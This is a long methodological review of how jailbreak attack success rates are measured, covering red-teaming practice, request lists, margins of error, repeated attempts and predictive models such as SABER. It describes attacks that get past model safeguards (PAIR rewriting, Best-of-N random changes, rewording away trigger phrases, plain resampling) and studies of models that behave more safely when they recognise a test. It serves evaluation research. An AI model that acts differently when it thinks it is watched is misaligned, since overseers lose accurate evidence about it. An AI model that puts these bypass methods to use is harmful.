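Even a valid ASR describes one attack at one setting with one number of attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call such figures incomplete rather than wrong. They ran PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly revises the request, using each of its three standard templates with one, two and three rounds of revision. Against the small open model Mistral-7B, the most successful of these nine combinations had an ASR of 69%, the average was 40%, and 88% of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one combination.

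They want researchers to report all three figures, along with the ASR at each setting. They call the 88% "union coverage" and summarise the distance between the best and the average as

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

which is 0.425 here. A value near 0 means that the published figure is typical of the attack, and a value near 1 means that the researchers found one setting that works far better than the rest.

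Maple and colleagues take most seriously the objection that researchers should report the highest attack success rate (ASR), because a real attacker would use the best setting. They answer that an attacker can also switch settings when one fails, so the best single setting understates the threat. They add that their proposal requires little extra work, since anyone who reports a best setting has already tested the others.

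Nine combinations, however, give an attacker more chances than one, and the team did not check how much repeated runs of the best combination would have narrowed the gap between 69% and 88%. The average also depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding several useless ones would lower the average and raise the variant sensitivity, though the attack would be just as dangerous.

Other distributional reports show how the ASR changes as the attacker makes more attempts. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments had an ASR of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. A reader who saw only one of these figures could think the model fairly secure or insecure, depending on the number of attempts it covered.

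Not all developers report results this way. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 did not show how ASRs changed with repeated attempts, and that Google described Gemini 3's safety only relative to earlier models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, resist most attacks but are more exposed than aggregate figures suggest.

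Choosing between two versions of a model is hard when their curves cross. Suppose the old version has an ASR of 5% after one attempt and 40% after a hundred, while the new version has 2% and 60%. The new version is safer against people who give up quickly but less safe against people who persist. A benchmark's designers could reasonably require the developer to choose the number of attempts before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering point on the curve. That rule would fix the deciding figure in advance, but the developer could still publish the rest of the curve.

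### Red teaming as a search for failures

People who see red teaming as an existence proof reject more of the benchmark approach. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works best on well-defined flaws, such as revealing a hidden credit card number, and fails when people treat it as a "seal of approval". Red teaming can assess a system only on the tests that someone ran.

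Some of the team attended a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON security conference, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as real vulnerabilities. This proportion is not an ASR, because it depends on what participants chose to submit and they attempted some of the 21 challenges more than others. The organisers had also fixed the challenges in advance, so participants could not discover unexpected kinds of failure. Some participants thought this meant the event was not red teaming.

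Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and surveyed 104 papers for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They describe red teaming as more qualitative, subjective and exploratory than many outsiders realise. Testers with little time sometimes stayed with one type of harm because the model produced it easily, which would distort any rate calculated from their attempts. Yet every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the strongest argument for keeping red teaming exploratory, because a benchmark can only count the kinds of failure its designers thought of.

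Microsoft's red team makes the same distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They say that benchmarks make it easy to compare models, whereas red teaming takes more human effort but can discover new categories of harm. For example, they investigated whether a language model connected to speech software could carry out scams in live conversation. They also warn that after finding a prompt that works, a team may not know how likely it or similar prompts are to work again.

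A red-teaming exercise that finds no weaknesses is even harder to interpret. *How to improve AI red teaming* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may be high even when a red team has not found any, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

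Few of these authors oppose measurement altogether. CSET says that comparing red-teaming results would be extremely valuable, and suggests testing models with and without their safeguards. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) presents qualitative work as a first stage. Experts explore a threat informally and gradually standardise their methods, then a language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations for a quantitative test. Anthropic also complained that the lack of standard practices made it hard to compare systems, and it has since published ASRs like those quoted above for Opus 4.5.

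Three of Feffer's team have also moved towards more structured testing in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red teams should adopt the methods of cybersecurity, including explicit threat models, repeatable exercises and consistent standards. It also reports criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in ASR rather than asking what harm would follow. Three of Friedler's co-authors returned to the subject in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events. The main observations given in the MacArthur Foundation's *Red teaming for public interest AI* are that red teaming is more effective while a system is still in development and that it can teach people about AI's limits, neither of which depends on an ASR.

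The case for attack success rates is strongest when a developer has to choose between versions of a model. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. If red teams find failures in every version, finding one does not show which version is safer. Counting failures is not much better unless the test conditions are fixed, because a team that finds twelve failures in the old version and nine in the new one may have had less time to test the new one.

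Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also defends tests that find no failures. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of requests, and a test of 520 independent requests finds no failures. The chance of that result is about 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, so it favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, and the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

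Kaur adds that in the first case the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. This is less impressive than it sounds because a single failure would also point to the safer model, since a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 requests. Kaur's result on rare harms is more useful. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower is half of it, even a clean test of 100,000 requests cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate. For catastrophic harms that rare, the sceptics are right that a benchmark cannot certify safety.

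Kaur agrees with the critics, however, that an attack's ASR is a poor guide to how well it shows whether a model is safe. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models can't tell them apart. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models but 10% against safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A developer comparing versions may therefore learn more from a weaker attack whose success rate differs between them than from a stronger one that usually succeeds against both.

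### Five questions of fact

Researchers can investigate much of what divides these positions by running tests. The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **Requests:** Do the requests on a test list represent what attackers want, and would a different list rank the models in the same order?
- **Attempts:** How quickly does the ASR rise as an attacker keeps trying, and do the curves for different models cross often enough to change a decision?
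- **Attacks:** How much of what real attackers could do does a test's collection of attacks and settings cover?
- **Grader:** How often is the grader wrong, and do its errors differ enough between models or attacks to create or hide a difference in safety?
- **Repeatability:** If the same team or another one ran the test again, how much would the ASR change?

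## Which harmful requests are tested

Nobody keeps a full list of the harmful things that attackers want from AI models, so the people who build jailbreak tests cannot draw a random sample that would let them generalise to all such requests. Instead, they write requests themselves, borrow them from earlier tests or have a model generate them, and they rarely say what population the finished list represents.

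Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a list of harmful requests for *JailbreakRadar*, which compares 17 attacks on nine models. They picked requests by hand from older lists, had a language model write more, and screened the results until they had ten for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure. The team tried about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two. They ranked these by the number of models that had responded safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories. Two reviewers then chose 24 per category, 264 in all, favouring short, direct requests that attacks could easily transform.

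Such rules also affect the test's results. Every request that passed the screening had a failure rate of at least 17% (2 of 12) on those models, however rare failures were among the 12,000. The benchmark's eight models later gave unsafe responses to 11.1% of the unmodified requests, but that figure applies only to requests selected in this way. The automatic grader used for screening was also imperfect. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, a request that all 12 models handled safely would have had a 34% chance of passing.

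A margin of error for a hand-picked list describes a hypothetical population of all the requests that the same people might have chosen by the same method. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of graders, instead uses a random sample of 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests, so sampling theory applies. Because the sample is a quarter of the whole, the margin is slightly smaller than usual (8.5 percentage points instead of 9.8 for a rate of 50%). However, this margin applies only to the rate on HarmBench, which is itself a hand-written list.

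### Margins of error, duplicates and clusters

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly drawn requests, the usual 95% margin is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 50 successes in 100 requests, that is 9.8 percentage points either way. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For 2 successes in 100 it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by collecting all the true rates that would make the observed result reasonably likely:

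(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 in 100, and 40.4% to 59.6% for 50 in 100.

When no attack succeeds, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero. A better approach is to calculate how high the true rate q could be before a result of no successes became improbable. The chance of no successes in 100 independent requests is (1 − q)^100, which drops to 5% when q is about 3%. A clean test of 100 requests is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For a list of n requests, the limit is roughly 3/n.

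These calculations treat each request as separate evidence, which is wrong for near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored pairs of AdvBench requests for similarity of meaning, with a maximum of 1. Of the 520 requests they examined, more than 45% scored 0.95 or above when paired with another request, and only 207 remained after they merged those scoring above 0.9. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, but the rate was still 16% at a looser threshold of 0.85, compared with 3.5% in an equally large set of school maths problems. Later studies, including Nguyen and colleagues', often cut AdvBench to 50 requests because of these duplicates.

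At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for 520 independent requests, 6.8 for 207 and 13.9 for 50. AdvBench's 520 requests include duplicates, so reporting a margin of 4.3 points for the full list overstates the precision. Duplicates also give their subjects extra weight. Chu and colleagues counted 24 AdvBench requests about bombs, so a model that has learned to refuse these does well on nearly 5% of the list.

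Repeated responses to the same request cause the same problem. Survey statisticians allow for such clusters with the formula

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of responses, m is the number per request, and ρ measures how alike responses to the same request are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, graded 26,845 responses from the open model Qwen3-32B to only 55 requests. Treating every response as independent, they report a refusal rate of 44.7% ± 0.6 points. If the correlation between responses to the same request (ρ) were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 110 and the margin about 9 points. That is close to the roughly ±10 points they report for compliance rates calculated across requests.

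Pooling results across models has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests on each of three models, counted them as 150 cases, and sensibly made no claim of statistical significance. If a request that succeeds on one model tends to succeed on the others, 150 cases contain less information than 150 different requests would.

### Harmless requests and category weights

Testing more requests would not help if some of them are harmless. Chu and colleagues sent their 160 requests to the models without any attack, and the grader counted between 31% (Llama 2) and 52% (Vicuna) as successes. Either these models often comply with harmful requests without an attack, or many of the requests aren't harmful.

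Chouldechova and colleagues re-read the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Two annotators had checked every request for the original study, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the policy for only one request. They considered seven others borderline and two harmless. Many of the ten ask whether the model can do a task but don't give the details it would need. One asks for persuasive phone scripts for a campaign, and Llama 3 responded with a template too generic to persuade anyone. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, but across the nine models, the unmodified requests in this category had an average success rate of 86%.

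Harmless requests push the attack success rate (ASR) up and also make models look more alike. If a share h of the list is harmless, then

measured ASR = (1 − h) × a + h × b

where a is the success rate on the harmful requests and b is the share of harmless ones that end up as recorded successes. Suppose 20% of a list is harmless and every model answers all of it. A model with a true rate of 10% scores 28%, and one with 20% scores 36%. The second model is twice as easy to jailbreak but looks only about 1.3 times as easy.

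They can also make attacks appear to improve safety. In the political category, the average success rate was 70% with an attack and 86% without one. Chu and colleagues saw the same pattern in several categories for Llama 3.1 and suggest that the model's safeguards react to the jailbreak text itself.

The number of requests in each category also affects the estimate. Chu and colleagues use ten for every category, so impersonation counts as much as terrorism. The table splits their categories into two groups by how often the unmodified requests succeeded, and gives the average results for each group.

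| Categories | No attack, all models | GPT-4 under attack | PaLM 2 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with low rates before any attack, such as terrorism and malware | 15% | 45% | 51% |
| Six with high rates before any attack, such as adult content and politics | 85% | 85% | 58% |
| All 16, weighted equally | 41% | 60% | 54% |

GPT-4 looks easier to jailbreak than Google's PaLM 2 when all categories have equal weight, which gives the six high-rate categories 37.5% of the total. If those six had less than about 17%, as they would for someone worried mainly about terrorism and malware, PaLM 2 would look easier to jailbreak.

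Comparing categories of requests is even riskier. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests on one subject may be much harder than those on another, as a graduate exam is harder than a beginner's test. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, because the difference would then show which kind of misuse the model helps with more often in practice.

Small categories make the estimates less precise. MLCommons has 24 requests per hazard, so the margin of error for one attack on one model is about 20 percentage points at a 50% success rate. The published rate of 1.56% for violent crimes without attacks amounts to 3 unsafe responses in 192. Maple, Yucel and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard because the small number of requests and grader error prevent them from giving adequate margins of error yet.

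### Trigger words and public lists

Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording of the standard lists. The requests are full of phrases such as "without getting caught", which few real attackers would type and which models have learned to refuse. When they reworded requests to avoid these cues while keeping the harmful purpose, average success rates on ten models rose from around 10% or less to more than 75%.

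That result suggests that when few plainly worded requests succeed, the models may be recognizing certain words more than harmful aims. It doesn't mean that the models would fail three-quarters of the time in ordinary use, because the rewording moved some requests into fictional settings and so worked partly as an attack.

A request's wording can also affect which attack appears strongest. The attack with the highest average success rate in Chu and colleagues' study always keeps the original question in its prompt. On terrorism requests to Llama 3.1, it succeeded less often than generally weaker attacks that replace or disguise the question's words. Chu and colleagues think the sensitive phrases in the question may have triggered the safeguards. The attacks might have ranked differently on a list of less blunt requests.

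Public lists of harmful requests also become less reliable with age. AdvBench has been available since 2023, so a low jailbreak success rate on it could mean that safeguards have improved or only that models have seen its requests in training. MLCommons still takes its jailbreak requests from the public half of AILuminate but plans to switch to the secret half. If it ran both halves once on the same models, a markedly lower success rate on the public half would suggest leakage into training data. Definitions of harm change too. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues published their study.

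### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because a request looks like part of a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six open models it covers have internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Zhuang and Aranguri compared how often Qwen3-32B refused depending on what it wrote in its reasoning. It refused 34.7% of the time when it did not mention a test, 79.8% when it wrote that the user might be testing its safety limits, and 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities. Part of the 45-point gap between the first two rates arises because different requests prompt different reasoning. The gap is 35 points when every request is weighted equally.

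If the model behaved in real use as it did when it didn't mention being tested, it would comply 65% of the time, compared with the 55% measured across the whole experiment. This ten-point gap is probably towards the high end for this model, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 requests that most often made it mention testing.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models, with and without added statements about the situation. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. The last result doesn't fit their conclusion that test results overstate safety, because models that behaved well only under observation should have complied more when told that the situation was real.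 Calling the situation hypothetical did raise compliance in some models, by 30 points in one case.

Evidence from a leading commercial model is more limited. When Anthropic (2026) suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often. In a system card passage quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same caution would carry over to real use. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to check.

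Test recognition therefore looks like a source of error, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the wording, so no single correction would work for every ASR.

### Comparing models on the same requests

Some of these errors matter less when two models receive the same list, but the gain in precision depends on how far their failures overlap. Let b be the number of requests that jailbreak only model A, and c the number that jailbreak only model B. The difference between their success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

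√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Requests on which the models agree affect the calculation only by counting towards n. Suppose A fails on 50 of 100 requests and B fails on 42. If both fail on the same 40 requests, then only A fails on 10 (b) and only B fails on 2 (c), and the 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is 6.6 points.

Readers can't work out the overlap from the totals alone. If only 22 requests jailbreak both models, then b is 28 and c is 20. The rates are still 50% and 42%, but the margin is 13.5 points, barely below the 13.8 points for separate random lists. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the team publishes the outcome for each request or reports a paired test. Nayan and colleagues used one such test, McNemar's test, to compare responses to the same requests in different framings. It checks whether a split such as 10 to 2 is too uneven to be chance.

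Pairing reduces only the sampling error. If the list is full of harmless questions, it will compare the models precisely on harmless questions.

### Blocked calls, suspended accounts and missing responses

Some requests on a list produce no response to grade. If the developer's filter blocks a request, the safeguard has worked, and the attempt should count as a failed attack. A network time-out is not evidence about the model, and the team should run the request again. Software often returns both as errors, so a team that deletes all errors also deletes the blocked requests, which raises the ASR just as dropping refusals would.

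Counting every missing attempt as a failure, and then every one as a success, gives the lowest and highest possible success rates. If 20 of 100 calls return nothing and 16 of the other 80 succeed, the reported rate is 20%, but the true rate for the list is between 16% and 36%. Zhuang and Aranguri dropped 655 responses that were too short to grade. These were only 2.4% of the total, but depending on how many were refusals, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 43.6% to 46.0%, a wider range than the ±0.6 points they report.

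Account suspensions can leave a non-random part of the request list untested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries often led companies to suspend the researchers' accounts. The study excluded commercial models, partly because interrupted runs could bias the sample. If a team works through its list by category and loses its account halfway, the later categories go untested. Sending the requests in random order would at least make the completed part a random sample of the list.

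Whether a suspension also counts as a successful defence depends on the threat model. A suspension stops an attacker who has one account but only delays one who can open another.

Whole models can also be missing from the results. MLCommons selected ten but lost two when the company hosting them changed its service. Its team also replaced invalid attack prompts with prompts made by another attack of the same type. The replacements may differ from the originals, just as people who are hard to reach may differ from the neighbours a pollster interviews instead.

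### Tracking one model with a fixed list

A developer could reply that much of this doesn't matter if it only wants to know whether the new version of a model is safer than the last. It can run the same 100 requests on both versions, and the list doesn't have to be representative because its faults affect both.

If the jailbreak success rate on a fixed list of requests jumps from 5% to 20%, something has gone wrong with the safeguards, whatever population the requests represent. A fall is harder to interpret because it can have causes other than better safeguards. The requests may leak into training data, developers may train models to refuse their particular wording, and newer models may be better at recognising a well-known test.

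The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting a new model's behavior. One used real prompts collected because earlier models had misbehaved on them, and the other used a uniform random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. For types of prohibited content whose frequency in real use had changed by at least half between releases, the collected prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the random sample.

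Part of the reason may be regression to the mean. When prompts are chosen because one model failed on them, the next model will tend to do better on them even if it is no safer overall. The study covers misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, so the result may not carry over to deliberate jailbreaks. Still, difficult prompts did poorly at the task for which a fixed list seems safest.

Lists of test requests also change over time. The average drop in safe responses under attack was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark and 7.6 in version 1.0. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop as an improvement in safety, because the requests, models, attacks and grader all changed.

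### Drawing requests from real use

OpenAI's study by Williams and colleagues shows what a real sampling frame could look like. They took conversations at random, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. These conversations prompted far fewer signs that the model recognized a test than standard safety tests did, and about as many as real traffic.

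The frame still leaves out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attachments. Someone planning a fraud would have good reason to use one of these. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low, and on average they were no more accurate than assuming the rate would not change. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error from relying on the previous model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

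A uniform sample of conversations would be an inefficient way to find jailbreak attempts. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an attempt, a sample of 100,000 would include only about ten. A developer could instead sample one in ten of the conversations that its misuse filters had flagged and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each flagged conversation 10 times and each unflagged one 1,000 times. The unflagged conversations are needed to represent attackers who got past the filters. Human reviewers would then have to work out the underlying request in each attempt, since real attackers have already disguised their requests.

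The developer could then test the same models, with the same attacks and grader, on this sample and on a list such as HarmBench. If the models ranked in the same order on both, with similar gaps between them, hand-written lists would be good enough for comparing models, despite their faults. If the order changed, published rankings would partly reflect which requests the benchmark's designers chose. Outside researchers could run a rougher version of this test with public chat logs, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate than OpenAI's own data but still informative.

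## How many attempts count as one success

Suppose every request on a list has a 1% chance of jailbreaking a model each time someone sends it. If one successful attempt is enough to count a request as a success, the attack success rate (ASR) is about 1% with one attempt per request (ASR@1) and about 98% with 392 (ASR@392), even with the same list and an error-free grader. Papers often call both "ASR". Reading one as the other is a specification error, which a longer list or a better grader would not fix.

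### How the chance of success grows with attempts

If an attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, and p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 60% after 90. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the attack is no more effective per attempt after 90 tries than after one. For small p, an attacker needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance of at least one success and about 3/p for a 95% chance.

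Published tests allow this many attempts. In JailbreakBench, PAIR could make up to 90 attempts per request. The 89% that Huang and co-authors reported came from 392 responses per request, spread over 49 model settings.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated that experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to find out how much the settings had contributed. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When one success among the 49 responses was enough, the ASR rose with temperature.

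The difference arises because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success across more requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Suppose two requests have success chances of 40% and 0%, an average of 20%. After 49 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded at least once and the second has not, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%. If the chances are 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but the ASR after 49 attempts is 96%.

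### Sending the same request again

If extra attempts alone can raise an ASR this much, a fair test of an attack has to compare it with sending the unmodified request equally often. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 chances per request, but tried each unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 chances on Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded. The best attack in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

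That comparison is only rough, because the two teams used different graders and few people run a model at a temperature of 2.0. The list also contained many harmless requests, and 31% of all the requests on it succeeded on the first attempt. Still, most of the attacks in the study may have achieved little more than repeating the requests would have.

Resampling was much less effective on the leading models of 2024. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to a request and resends it until a version works. The researchers compared this with sending the unaltered request 500 times at a temperature of 1. On three commercial models, the random changes gave an ASR 3.5 to 22 times as high. An attack can therefore be much better than plain repetition, but readers can tell only if the researchers ran both with the same number of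 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested plain repetition at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three graders recorded a success. After 100 responses per request, phrase matching gave an ASR of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with StrongREJECT's instructions gave 50%. An informal manual check found about 42%.

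Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request, and one such mistake in 100 responses is enough to count a request as jailbroken. Still, the hand check suggests that roughly two in five requests eventually got real help from a model that had refused all of them at first. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful responses unlikely but not impossible.

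They also showed that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, against 32% for one that uses a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional attack got one response. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the fictional attack five responses, the rates became 16% and 66%.

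The number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. A single search also has only one starting point, so it explores fewer ways of rewording the request. Nguyen and colleagues changed both at once and did not repeat the runs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Why the average hides the risk

The formula for repeated attempts applies to one request with one value of p. The requests in a list have different values of p, so the average p is a poor predictor of how many of them repeated attempts will jailbreak.

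Suppose every request to one model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, while on another model 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both models have an ASR@1 of 1%, but ASR@100 is 63% for the first and still 1% for the second.

Real models fall between these extremes. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 4.5 that VentureBeat reported, the ASR rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. If every request had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the ASR would have reached 99%, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

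*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two defences on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using 100 requests with 100 attempts each. One defence, which asks the model to check each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, which screens requests with a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Although the self-check let through far fewer attempts, it failed at least once on 12 requests, compared with 10 for the classifier.

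The self-check let through at most about 20 of the 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests, while the classifier may have let through as many as 440, concentrated on 10 requests. The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence works better against a persistent attacker, but it is enough to show that the 99.8% figure was misleading.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

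Sending every request 1,000 times is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that predicts the ASR at a large number of attempts from a smaller test.

A simpler method would be to take the share of 100 attempts that worked on each request as p, and estimate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^1,000. But requests with no successes in the test get a p of zero, so the formula treats them as safe no matter how many attempts are made. A request with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

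SABER instead estimates how the chances of success vary across the whole list. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The average chance of success is α ÷ (α + β). When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as the chance approaches zero, so many requests on the list rarely succeed.

To find α and β, the tester makes m attempts at each request and counts the successes, x. For any given α and β, the probability of x successes is

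C(m, x) × B(x + α, m − x + β) ÷ B(α, β)

C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of m, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer multiplies these probabilities across all the requests and searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its chance of success is low, but that chance isn't set to zero.

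The last step averages (1 − p)^K over the fitted curve. The result is the share of requests on which all K attempts fail:

1 − ASR@K = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + K − 1)/(α + β + K − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request where every earlier one has failed. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which makes the first factor 4 ÷ 4.4 and ASR@1 9%. After 100 failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only 0.4 ÷ 104.4, or about 0.4%, because the requests that have resisted every attempt so far are mostly hard ones.

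The table compares this list with two others that have the same ASR@1.

| How success chances vary across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has the same chance | 9% | 61% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| 9% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

For large K, the long product is close to a constant multiplied by K^(−α). The tester can therefore start from the measured ASR@m and use

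ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (m ÷ K)^α

When α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. The unbroken share therefore falls from 26% at 100 attempts to about 11% at 1,000. The simple shortcut would have predicted that the broken share stayed at about 74% instead of rising to 89%.

### How well the prediction works

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two graders. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1,000 from samples of 100. The abstract and results table give an average error of 1.66 percentage points for SABER, compared with 12.04 for the simple shortcut. The introduction gives the same figure for the shortcut but 1.25 for SABER. The 12 errors in the table average 1.66, so 1.25 is probably a mistake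 or left over from an earlier draft.

Half of the 12 true rates were above 97%, so a prediction didn't have to be far too low to look bad. The largest error was 6 points, on a true rate of 89%. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to underestimate, which is the wrong direction for a safety test because it makes models look safer than they are.

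The Beta curve passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. It also assumes that every request will eventually succeed, which may be false if a filter always blocks some of them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds, so the ASR levels off below 100%.

Their data also contain a real case of one attack overtaking another. A model trained to write attack text did better against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt than the random changes that Hughes and colleagues use. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 their ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. Anyone who chose between the two by ASR@1 and then made 15 attempts would have used the weaker attack.

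Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier, without a theory of how requests differ. In their data, the negative logarithm of the ASR roughly followed a decreasing power law, a × K^(−b). They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 points. These predictions were also too low for models with a high final ASR. Feng and colleagues show that the two formulas nearly agree when the ASR is close to 100%.

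Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In his tests on small open models, the share of unbroken requests fell faster and faster as attempts increased. He fitted his own curve and Feng and colleagues' Beta curve to data from up to 100 attempts, then checked both against 10,000 attempts. On two language models, the Beta curve misjudged the unbroken share by factors of about 1.7 and 2, compared with 1.2 for his curve. If the exponent grows, this would help explain why the earlier methods predict too low an ASR.

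The dispute matters little for most purposes. If 2% of requests remain unbroken and the prediction is 4%, the predicted ASR is 96% instead of 98%. The dispute matters more for estimating how many attempts it takes to break the hardest requests, because that depends on the part of the curve that a test of 100 attempts barely covers.

Biroli also explains why others had seen the curve steepen suddenly at very large numbers of attempts. On a list of 400 requests, nearly all eventually succeed, and the curve then depends on the hardest one. In his data, a longer list moved the steepening to a higher number of attempts, so it came from the length of the list and not from the model.

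### When attempts are not independent

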